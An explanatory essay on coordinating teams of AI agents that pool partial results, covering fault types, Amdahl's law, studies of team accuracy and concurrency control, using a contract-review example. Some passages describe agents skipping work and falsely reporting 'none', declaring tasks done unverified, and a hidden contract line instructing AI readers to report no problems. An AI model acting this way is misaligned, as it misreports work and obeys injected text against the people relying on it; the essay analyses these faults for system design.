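# Coordination and fault tolerance when many AI agents pool partial results

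## How agents split a job, pool the results and fail

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can read files, use tools and work through a task over many steps. When a job is too large for one agent, its owner can divide it among several agents, called workers. Each worker does one part and returns a partial result. A coordinator, which may be a program, another agent or a person, hands out the parts and combines the results.

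Computer scientists have studied this arrangement for decades as distributed computing, with ordinary machines as the workers. They assume that some machines will be slow, crash or return wrong answers, and they have remedies for each problem. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) argues that teams of AI agents run into the same problems however well people write the prompts. Meiklejohn, who built distributed databases before he started writing software with agents, considers it an open question how many of the remedies carry over to workers that hallucinate and lose context.

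Suppose a company holds 1,000 contracts and requires each one to cap the company's liability. A coordinator gives 50 contracts to each of 20 agents, asks each agent to list the clauses that break the rule, and pools the 20 lists. The job has the same structure as MapReduce, Google's system for processing large amounts of data on many machines (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004). In MapReduce, the programmer writes a map function, which turns each piece of input into keyed intermediate results, and a reduce function, which merges all the results that share a key. Here, reading a contract is the map step and pooling the lists is the reduce step. But a map function is ordinary code, while the agents have to read each contract and judge whether it breaks the rule.

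### From splitting to combining

One agent reading all 1,000 contracts itself would take longer than a team and would probably do worse. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested single models on inputs of increasing length. On a simple look-up task, most models lost accuracy rapidly past some tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The paper also argues that if a single model's losses grow faster than in proportion to the length of the input, while the loss on each fixed-size piece stays bounded, then beyond some length a team of weaker models that divides the input must do better. This argument depends almost entirely on the first assumption. The measurements are consistent with that assumption, but they stop at 128,000 tokens and come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o, so the length at which a team does better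 may well be greater today.

Dividing the job brings losses of its own. Xu and colleagues write the quality of the final answer, as a fraction of the ideal, as a product of three ratios:

$$\rho_{\text{sys}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{task}}$ is the best score achievable by combining perfect partial results, relative to the ideal score. The ratio $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ compares the actual combiner with the best possible one when both receive those perfect partial results. $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is the fraction of the score that remains when the workers' real output replaces the perfect output. If the three are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, the final list scores about 81% of the ideal, although no single stage looks bad. Nobody can calculate these ratios directly from the scores of a running system, and Xu and colleagues had to use proxies.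 The ratios are still a good guide to which stage to check for losses.

Splitting a job can destroy information. Suppose a master agreement caps the company's liability and a later amendment removes the cap. If the two documents go to different agents, neither will see a breach, however carefully it reads. Xu and colleagues tested an equivalent case, a script with one character's name masked and clues to the name scattered throughout the text. Splitting did badly on that task. They also tried overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens with one model, but the gains across their tasks were mixed and mostly marginal.

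Assigning the parts is a separate step because each part often needs a different instruction from the whole job. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, each worker must return its two smallest numbers, since the second-smallest overall may be the smallest or the second-smallest in its own piece. If the company wants its ten worst clauses, each agent has to send its ten worst. A coordinator that asks each of 20 agents for only "the worst clause" can miss some of the ten, even if every agent answers correctly.

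*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from around mid-2025 on something close to the agents' job. Each model was given 4,128 questions about 102 real commercial contracts and told to quote the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". When the contract did hold a relevant clause, GPT-4.1 wrongly answered that it held none 7.1% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.1%, and a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, 30.6%. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, never made this mistake, but it was among the worst on overall correctness, presumably because it nearly always quoted something. The paper compared two models by clause type, and both scored near zero on uncapped liability. These models are more than a year old, so the rates will have changed. Rare clauses were the hard ones, which matters more for the example than the exact rates, because a company usually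 looks for rare clauses.

Reporting can introduce errors even when the agent has read its documents correctly. "No issues found" can mean that the agent read all 50 contracts and found nothing, or that it read 38 and could not open the other 12. A coordinator may accept the report without checking it. In the coding experiments in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), agents declared their own subtasks complete, and the system did not independently verify that the code passed its tests.

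Finally, the coordinator combines the lists. If it is also a language model, it may wrongly merge two entries that both say "clause 14.2" but come from different contracts, or drop a few lines while tidying the format. Xu and colleagues compared two combining prompts. A planning agent wrote one of them, taking the whole job into account, while the other was a plain prompt that had each worker solve its piece in isolation. The plain prompt lost noticeably more.

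### Centralized and decentralized teams

The contracts job uses a centralized team, in which the coordinator assigns every part and the agents report only to it. In a decentralized team, the 20 agents would share one list of 1,000 contracts and decide among themselves who reads what, claiming contracts as they went.

Mieczkowski and colleagues take the tradeoff between using a coordinator and letting agents claim their own work directly from distributed computing. With a coordinator, 20 agents need 20 lines of communication; if every agent can write to every other, they need 190. A coordinator can also make sure that only one agent at a time changes a shared file. But when each agent is assigned a fixed share of 50 contracts, the whole team has to wait for its slowest member (a straggler), and if the coordinator fails, so does the job. Agents that claim their own work can pick up what a slow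 one has left, but they can also claim the same contract twice or overwrite each other's entries in the shared list.

### Stopping, inventing and skipping

Suppose one agent stops after its thirtieth contract and sends nothing more. This is a crash fault. The agent may have hit the limit of its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, or it may have stopped responding for some other reason. Crashes are the easiest faults to notice. In *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems*, Treaster describes the usual detector, a heartbeat. Every machine sends a short message at intervals, and a monitor marks a machine as failed if it stays silent too long. A heartbeat shows only that an agent is running, so an agent can send it on time while filling its list with nonsense.

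Suppose instead that an agent returns a full list, but four of the clauses on it appear in no contract. This is a Byzantine fault, in which a worker may send anything, including different messages to different recipients. The cause can be malice, but software bugs and hallucinating models also count, as do hacked machines, because a protocol that withstands arbitrary output does not depend on the cause. Meiklejohn calls every agent a potential Byzantine actor every time it responds. That fairly describes what a language model can output, but it is little help to a designer. Treaster cites the classic limit that among 3*m* + 1 workers, nothing can guarantee correct operation once more than *m* are Byzantine. For 20 agents *m* is six, so correct operation cannot be guaranteed if all 20 may fail at once.

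An agent could also skip the reading and report "none" for all 50 contracts. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, call a worker rational if it departs from the protocol exactly when doing so raises its net benefit, after accounting for resources such as computing time. An honest worker, which they call "altruistic", follows the protocol even when it would gain by departing from it. Skipping is attractive because reading takes computing time and "none" is usually right. An agent that answered "none" to every question in the test set of Liu and colleagues, without reading anything, would have been right on the 70% of questions that had no relevant clause.

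An empty list also doesn't show that an agent failed to read its contracts. If one contract in a hundred breaks the rule, and breaches occur at random, the chance that a batch of 50 holds no breach is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Around twelve of the 20 agents should then report "none" if they all do their work properly, so one more that reported "none" without reading its batch would be hard to notice.

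Defences against Byzantine faults may not work against skipping because, as Aiyer and colleagues point out, they need a bound on the number of faulty workers. If every worker gains by skipping, there is no reason to expect the number who do it to stay within that bound. But a scheme that plans only for self-interest can fail because of a single broken worker whose behaviour benefits nobody.

To a coordinator, though, shirking and honest error can look identical. Liu and colleagues label false "no related clause" answers "laziness", but they offer this as only one possible explanation, alongside low confidence. One of their results fits the idea that effort matters. In all five Qwen3 versions that they tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, the rate of these false answers was lower with reasoning on (11.0% versus 24.8% for the standard 8B version). However, overall correctness was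 also lower in four of the five.

### Safety and liveness

Engineers divide the guarantees they want from such a system into safety and liveness. Safety means that the system never accepts a wrong or inconsistent result, and liveness means that it eventually produces a result. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes this distinction, which Leslie Lamport introduced. A safety violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone, whereas no finite stretch of execution can violate liveness, because the required outcome may still follow. The paper also proves that every property of a program's execution is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

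It is easy to get one guarantee by giving up the other. A coordinator can avoid publishing a wrong list by never publishing one, and the newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

The agent that stops after thirty contracts threatens liveness, because a coordinator that insists on 20 lists will wait for ever. It can set a deadline and go ahead with 19. But unless the final list flags the missing contracts as unread, the company will take them for clean, and the coordinator has bought liveness with safety. The agent that invents clauses breaks safety at the moment the coordinator accepts its list. So does the agent that skips the reading, whenever one of its 50 contracts really was in breach, and it will probably be the first to report. (A demand for the list *by Friday* is, on the strict definition, a safety property: if Friday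 passes without a list, nothing can repair it.)

### What an agent's "own goals" can be

An agent has goals of its own if something other than its assigned task systematically shapes what it reports, whether or not it wants anything as a person does. This influence can be payment, a trained objective or another party's instructions, and the fault class depends on which it is.

Payment is the simplest motive. If an outside firm runs some of the 20 agents and earns a fee per contract reviewed, it gains by using a cheaper model or by giving the model only the first pages of each contract. The motive belongs to the firm, and the coordinator can write down the firm's costs and benefits. Aiyer and colleagues assume a known utility function, so their rational worker fits this case.

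A trained objective is harder to write down. Developers reward a model during training for outputs that score well, but an output may score well without finding every bad clause. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite evidence that language models often favor being helpful and agreeable over being honest. An agent with that tendency might report a finished review because people like to receive one. It isn't working for a fee, so a fine may not change its behavior. Such an agent would count as Byzantine under Aiyer and colleagues' definition, which includes nodes that optimize for some unknown utility function.

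Agents can also pick up instructions from the documents they read. A supplier could hide a line in its standard contract telling any AI reader to report no problems, and an agent that obeys it acts in the supplier's interest. In the older vocabulary of distributed computing, that agent is a compromised machine, which is also a Byzantine fault. But a standard contract appears many times among 1,000 contracts, so the same line could reach most of the team on the same day.

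### How far agents resemble machines

Mieczkowski and colleagues base the comparison with distributed systems on four shared properties: independence, communication, concurrency and fallibility. Each agent works from its own local context and sees only part of the whole. Agents share no memory and coordinate by sending messages. Several work at once, so they may act on stale information. Agents can also hallucinate or stall, and machines can crash or return corrupted data.

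They concede two mismatches between machines and agents. First, machines exchange messages in a fixed format, while agents write in natural language, which leaves room for interpretation. Two honest agents may disagree about whether a cap of a hundred times the contract's value counts as a cap at all. Second, agents' failures are semantic and probabilistic. A program can reject a list with a missing field, but an entry that cites a real clause and misunderstands it looks correct until somebody reads the contract. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, notes the same difference and concludes that engineers should adapt what worked for machines.

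Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that the mismatches make the comparison more useful, because a gap between prediction and behaviour shows where new theory is needed. That seems right for researchers, but someone who deploys a team today may find the gap only after a remedy has failed unnoticed. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured speed, conflicts and delays in teams of up to five copies of one model, and left redundancy, verification and consensus to future work. The comparison therefore has the least direct support on fault tolerance.

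Standard remedies for faults rely on some mix of four assumptions. The first is that faults are independent. If two agents each miss a clause 7% of the time for unrelated reasons, both miss it about 0.5% of the time, but if they run on the same model and misread the same wording, both miss it nearly 7% of the time. The second is that faults are few, which would no longer hold if a hidden instruction in a shared template made many agents fail at once. Many remedies also assume that every agent outside the faulty minority follows the protocol, for example by reading all 50 of its assigned contracts. The fourth assumption is that tasks are repeatable. If a machine fails, the coordinator can rerun its part elsewhere and expect the same answer, and if two machines disagree on a deterministic task, at least one must be faulty. But two agents can disagree after reading the same contract carefully,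 and one agent can give different answers on two readings.

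## How much faster a team works, and what its messages cost

Even if no agent fails, 20 agents rarely finish a job 20 times as fast as one. Some steps can't start until others finish, and the agents spend time and tokens keeping each other informed.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose one agent would need a day for the whole job. Call *p* the fraction of that day that goes on work several agents could do at once, such as reading separate contracts. The remaining fraction, 1 − *p*, goes on steps that have to happen in order, such as merging the lists. If *s* agents share the parallel work equally, it takes *p*/*s* of a day, while the serial work still takes 1 − *p*. The speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new time:

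$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. For five agents it gives:

$$p=0.9:\ \frac{1}{0.1+0.18}\approx 3.6 \qquad p=0.5:\ \frac{1}{0.5+0.1}\approx 1.7 \qquad p=0.2:\ \frac{1}{0.8+0.04}\approx 1.2$$

As the team grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). That limit is 10 when *p* is 0.9, 2 when *p* is 0.5, and 1.25 when *p* is 0.2.

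If reading takes up 95% of the contracts job and merging 5%, 20 agents finish about ten times as fast as one. Merging then takes about half of the remaining time, so the company would gain more from a faster merge than from another 20 readers. This speedup is a best case, because Amdahl's law assumes that the agents have equal shares of the reading and that messages take no time.

### How the number of channels grows

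A team of *n* agents that talk freely has up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, one for each pair. Five agents have 10, and 20 agents have the 190 given earlier. Doubling the size of the team roughly quadruples the number of possible channels, though agents don't have to use them all. With a coordinator, there are only about *n* channels.

To illustrate how this changes Amdahl's result, suppose each channel adds 1% of the single agent's time to the job, none of it overlapping with other work, and *p* is 0.9. A team that talks freely is then fastest with five agents, at 2.6 times the speed of one. With ten agents it is 1.6 times as fast as one, and with 20 it takes twice as long as one. Under a coordinator, ten agents are 3.4 times as fast as one and 20 are 2.9 times as fast, but the coordinator has to read all the reports itself, in one context window.

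### Teams of one to five coding agents

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured these effects in teams of one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each team had to write 20 small Python functions that made up a maths library, a sales-data pipeline or a graphics program. In the parallel version of each project, 18 of the 20 functions were independent of each other. In the mixed version, ten functions formed a chain, each needing the one before it, and in the serial version 16 did. The three versions correspond to *p* = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

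In one experiment, a program assigned every function before the run began and gave each chain to a single agent. In the other, the agents claimed functions themselves and discussed who should do what. The assigning program used no tokens and never made agents wait, so using it to represent a language model coordinator overstates that coordinator's efficiency.

When the program assigned the work, teams sped up most on parallel projects, less on mixed projects and hardly at all on serial ones, which is the order Amdahl's law predicts. On parallel projects, they worked only 2.19 times as fast as one agent, significantly below the law's limit. Most of that shortfall came from the Gemini and GPT-5.2 teams. The Claude teams, taken alone, were not significantly below the limit.

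Across all the runs, the median speed-up was 1.36 with assigned work and 0.88 when agents claimed their own, so the typical self-organizing team was slower than a single agent.

Part of the reason was conflict over shared work. Two agents would edit the same file at once and one edit would wipe out the other, despite a lock meant to prevent this. Agents also replaced files that a teammate had written in an earlier round, and started on functions whose dependencies did not exist yet. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to three decimal places while another planned to use two. The median run had 19 failed tests along the way when agents claimed their own work, compared with 4 when the program assigned it.

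The self-organizing teams also sent far more messages, and the number rose with team size (a correlation of 0.48). They had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens on messages but completed nothing. One Claude agent announced in 13 consecutive rounds that it was blocked. In one Gemini run on a mixed project, 45% of all replies achieved nothing, and several just congratulated a teammate.

Letting agents claim their own work did reduce the delay from slow agents. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much longer the slowest agent in a round took than the average, and called this the straggler gap. The median gap was 1.42 seconds when agents claimed their own work and 2.64 seconds when they had fixed assignments, since a free agent could pick up what a slow one had not started. With fixed assignments, the gap was wider on mixed projects (3.91 seconds) than on parallel ones (1.73 seconds).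 Saving about a second per round was not enough to make up for the conflicts, but the savings might be large enough in a job where one agent can stall for an hour.

Token use often rose faster than speed. On serial projects with assigned work, teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and worked 1.13 times as fast. When agents claimed their own work, adding agents increased token use but had no detectable effect on speed.

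The comparison probably understates how badly the self-organizing teams did. The experimenters retried timed-out runs up to twice and dropped those that never finished. All 91 retries came from self-organizing teams, 60 of them from GPT-5.2. On the other hand, agents have many more chances to conflict in a coding project whose parts must fit together than in 1,000 separate contracts.

### Accuracy at matched compute

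A faster team is of little use if its answers are worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares the accuracy of teams and single agents. The April 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organizing the agents. The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest.

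Besides the single agent, there were four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team had an orchestrator (a coordinating agent) that directed three others and checked their work. In a decentralized team, three agents debated for three rounds. A hybrid team had an orchestrator, and the other agents could also message each other.

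All of them had the same prompts and tools, and Kim and colleagues matched their compute at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so that a team could not score higher just by using more tokens. For each benchmark, the table shows the best and worst teams' scores as relative changes from the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
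| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change was −0.3%, so the kind of task matters much more than whether a team does it. Agents can work on a financial question in parallel, with one reading the news, another going through company filings and a third looking at operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft can't usefully be divided this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. In a centralized team, one agent researched the recipe, which takes a single look-up, another checked the inventory, which every agent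 could already see, and a third crafted the item. Kim and colleagues count only the crafting as necessary.

Kim and colleagues matched compute less closely than it sounds. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that Kim and colleagues describe no token ceiling enforced during a run, and that centralized teams took 27.7 turns against the single agent's 7.2. Centralized teams and single agents succeeded about equally often (46.3% and 46.6%), yet the single agents had roughly three times as many successes per token. They can't have used the same total number of tokens, so the matching must have left some out. Any error in the matching favours the teams, which makes the losses in the table more convincing than the gains.

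### How well the scores can be predicted

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict a configuration's score from the model's capability, the task and measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations held out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little.

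The regression also produced a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. On two benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. But the statistical term behind it is no longer significant (*p* = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for the 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks. The weaker finding that configurations score higher where the single agent already does well still holds.

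Yang and Shi raise another problem with this kind of rule. A team's gain is its own score minus the single agent's, so a lucky run by the single agent raises the baseline and lowers the gain at the same time. The two will then appear to be inversely related even if they have nothing to do with each other. Let λ be the share of variation in the measured baselines that reflects real differences in capability, and β the true slope. If the two systems' chance errors are independent, the measured slope tends towards

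$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda)$$

When λ = 0.8 and there is no true relationship (β = 0), the slope is still −0.2. The check on 16 cases used only 20 tasks per case, so chance could have strongly affected its results.

### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report that errors grow 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralized teams, 5.1-fold in hybrid teams, and 4.4-fold in centralized teams, where an orchestrator checks the work. These figures cannot be ratios of failure rates, because the single agents failed 53% of the time, and even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often.

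The paper uses two measures of amplification. Task-level amplification, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is between about 1.1 and 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level amplification, an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. The figure for independent teams is hard to interpret because their members never coordinate, and the paper's own breakdown of errors gives them a coordination failure rate of zero.

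A simple model shows why checking should help, whatever the exact size of the effect. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) considers *n* agents that each independently make an error with probability *q*. The final result is wrong if any error gets through, so without checking its chance of being wrong is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is at most *n* times the chance for one agent. If a coordinator catches a fraction *d* of the errors, this upper limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*) times the chance for one agent. With 20 agents and a 5% error rate each, the final result is wrong 64% of the time without checking. A coordinator that catches half of the errors reduces this to 40%.

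Kim and colleagues' independent teams had three agents, for which the model's limit is 3. Banu cites 17.2 as a ratio of error rates and treats it as broadly consistent with the model, but the April revision does not define it as such a ratio.

In the regression, neither trace-level amplification (*p* = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools significantly predicted performance, but its interaction with the single agent's baseline did (*p* = 0.022). I would not conclude from the null result that errors don't spread.

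Kim and colleagues gave each kind of team one amplification value and used it for all six benchmarks. With only five distinct values, the regression could hardly separate amplification from everything else that differs between kinds of team. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) takes a more direct approach, measuring how each agent responds to errors and combining these measurements to predict how far an error will spread through the system.

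### Newer models and larger teams

Kim and colleagues tested their regression on three models they had not used to fit it (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), all on the web-research benchmark. For each model, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, but on 100 questions that gain could easily be chance. The gains for the two Gemini models were much larger, from 36% to 50% and from 34% to 48%. Teams can therefore still help stronger models, at least with web research.

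Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in customer service, with small and mid-sized models including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5. A single agent or a team of three handled airline, retail and telecom customers in about 7,950 simulated conversations. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. All three shared a token budget of four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation used.

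The team scored lower than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In the two comparisons where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, and the rule therefore predicts a benefit from using a team, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, with 5.5 times the single agent's median token use.

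Some of that loss comes from one flaw in the design. The orchestrator could not see the definitions of the database tools. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only 25% of the time. About 13% of the orders named a tool that did not exist. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised the 25% rate to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix. Their result is therefore good evidence against this team but weaker evidence against customer service teams in general. None of these studies includes the frontier models of autumn 2026.

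It is also unclear how large a team can usefully get. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. They concluded that, on a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents leaves each agent too little for reasoning. Yet in their own test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents. Its agents publish messages to a shared store and cite the ones they find useful, which helps other agents choose what to read. The paper attributes the poor scaling of earlier designs to agents that read without limit. If that is right, the quadratic growth in channels limits only teams that try to use every channel.

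### What a short report leaves out

Short reports use fewer tokens, but they can omit information that the coordinator needs. If an agent finds a clause that caps liability "except as set out in Schedule 3" and reports it as "capped", the coordinator cannot recover the exception from the report.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put this in terms of information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in an agent's context and *M* a message written from that context. The mutual information *I*(*Y*;*C*) is the amount by which knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. By a standard result called the data processing inequality,

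$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Anyone who has *C* could write the message *M* and then do whatever a reader of *M* would do, so the best possible answer from *C* is at least as good as the best possible answer from *M*. The two answers are equally good when the message keeps everything relevant to the question. A count of bad clauses is enough if the company only wants the total, but it doesn't identify the ten worst.

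However, the inequality assumes that the reader uses *C* perfectly, and real models overlook things in long inputs. Tran and Kiela show that once a single agent uses its context poorly enough, the theory allows well-made messages to work better. An agent with 1,000 contracts to read is in this position. The inequality also doesn't apply when an agent adds information from outside *C*, for instance by opening a document no other agent has read.

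Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts, using Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The single agent and each team had the same total number of thinking tokens. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. The differences were sometimes small. At 500 tokens, for example, the single agent averaged 39% and the debating team 38%.

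Compressing information repeatedly can do more harm than compressing it once. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) examined an existing simulation method that repeatedly summarizes its agents' states. Going from 100 to 500 agents raised the method's realism score only from 81.8% to 82.0%, while a measure of diversity among the agents fell from 43.2% to 33.3%. The paper's own method, which preserves more of the differences between agents, gained 2.4 points in realism over the same range. These agents were simulating a population, but a coordinator that summarizes summaries could similarly lose unusual findings, which are what the company is paying for in the contracts job.

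A coordinator can still make up for some omissions. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use facts established earlier in the task. The rate was 8.3% in centralized teams and 24.1% in independent ones. For the contracts, each report could quote the full clause and give its document and page. That uses more tokens than "capped", but the coordinator can then look up Schedule 3.

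## Conflicts when agents change the same work

Agents that edit a shared file can damage each other's work, unlike agents that only send reports to a coordinator. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' self-organizing teams, for example, agents overwrote each other's files. Database engineers call the simplest case of this kind of conflict a lost update.

Suppose the 20 agents keep their findings in one shared file, which currently holds 12 clauses.

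1. Agent A reads the file and gets 12 clauses.
2. Agent B reads the same 12 clauses.
3. A adds a clause from contract 310 and writes back a file of 13.
4. B adds a clause from contract 742 to the 12 it read, and writes back its own file of 13.

The file should now hold 14 clauses, but it holds 13 because A's clause is gone. Each agent correctly edited the version it had read, and neither gets an error message. *Contract-Coding* (2026) describes the same problem in software. One agent adds a "width" field to a shared interface and another adds "color". If the last write wins, one field disappears, and code that relies on it fails later.

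Databases have the same problem, but a database transaction usually takes milliseconds. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's transaction takes seconds to minutes, because the model is generating text for most of that time. The agent's context also keeps whatever the agent has read, so the agent goes on treating the old list as current unless something makes it look again.

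### Locks

A lock lets only one agent at a time use the file. A takes the lock, reads the file, edits it, writes it back and releases the lock. B has to wait until then, so it reads A's version with 13 clauses and writes back 14.

When agents use several files, the standard rule is two-phase locking. An agent takes a shared lock on each file it reads and an exclusive lock on each file it writes, and keeps all its locks until it has finished. The outcome is then the same as if the agents had worked one after another in some order, a property called serializability. But agents can deadlock. If agent A has locked the findings file and is waiting for the contract index, while agent B has locked the index and is waiting for the findings file, both will wait forever.

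Only one agent at a time can hold a shared lock, so Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from adding agents. If every task needs the same lock for a fraction *h* of its working time, the speed-up is at most 1/*h*.

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, ran into this limit. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, its researcher Wilson Lin describes experiments with hundreds of agents on a single project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three, which matches the formula if each agent needs the lock for a third to a half of its working time. Some agents forgot to release the lock or failed while holding it, and some updated the file without taking the lock.

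Lyu and colleagues tested two-phase locking on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same data. The agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another.

### Rejecting writes based on old versions

Optimistic concurrency control lets every agent read and edit freely, and checks for a conflict only when an agent writes. Suppose the store numbers each version of a file, and agents A and B both read version 7. A sends its new file marked "based on version 7", and the store accepts it as version 8. B's file is also based on version 7, so the store rejects it. B then reads version 8, adds its clause and writes version 9, which holds all 14 clauses.

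In the classical form, a transaction that fails the check starts over. A database loses very little work this way, but an agent loses all the reasoning it has done since it started. In the trials by Lyu and colleagues, there were 0.95 restarts per trial. The agents worked at 0.93 times the speed of agents working one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Agents also tend to read widely, for instance by searching a whole code repository, and every extra file is another possible reason for a restart.

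A store can instead reject the single write and let the agent keep its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built a system called STORM that does this. It accepts a write only if

$$v_g^{\text{obs}} = v_g^{\text{cur}} \quad \text{for every file } g \text{ that the agent has read,}$$

where $v_g^{\text{obs}}$ is the version the agent saw and $v_g^{\text{cur}}$ is the current one. After a rejection, the agent receives the current text and a list of what has changed. It also gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits.

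Using STORM, a team of a manager and four engineer agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on the code of 16 Python libraries. On average the team passed 82.5% of a library's tests, against 66.4% for a single agent. Two other four-engineer teams did slightly worse than the single agent. One gave each engineer a separate copy of the code and merged the copies at the end (63.8%). The other told engineers in the prompt to stay out of each other's files (65.4%), but they often broke that rule and silently overwrote each other's work.

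STORM's advantage over a single agent is less clear than its advantage over the other teams. Its run cost $292, while the single agent's cost about $66, based on the paper's cost figures. On the same measure, the STORM team scored below the single agent with both Qwen 3.6 Plus (70.5% against 75.3%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (63.2% against 65.2%). It still passed more tests in total because it did better on the libraries with the most tests.

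### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor also replaced its locks with optimistic control, and Lin calls the result simpler and more robust. The agents then began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes, so work continued for long periods without progress. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard problems. The version check may also have contributed, because a large change takes longer and depends on more files than a small one, so it is more likely to fail the check.

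The next design separated planners from workers. Planners explored the code, created tasks and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task, finished it and submitted the change without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems, and hundreds of workers could submit changes to the same branch "with minimal conflicts". One such team wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. Cursor had also tried an integrator agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

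This is a company's account of its own system, with no control group and no conflict counts. For the browser, Lin reports the amount of code and shows a screenshot, but gives no test results. Lin also says that the prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding software, so the separation of roles may not fully explain the results. Cursor had borrowed models from distributed computing and organizational design, and Lin concludes that "not all of them work for agents". The design Cursor kept is still a familiar one, in which some agents assign the work and the rest do it.

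### Separate files and stale reads

If a planner gives every agent its own files to change, no agent can erase another's update. But an agent can still act on something it read before another agent changed it.

Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live computing cluster where a faulty update had left three services running a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to create a test copy of one of them, matching whatever version the service was running. A listed the affected services before the copy existed. B read the version number 4.5 seconds into the run and created the copy at 6.1 seconds, and A repaired the three services at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the copy still ran the bad version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have run the good version.

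In the contracts job, one agent could summarize a supplier's position from the findings file just before another agent corrects an entry in that file. The summary would then rely on the uncorrected entry. A rule about which agent can write where would not prevent this, because the two agents never write to the same object.

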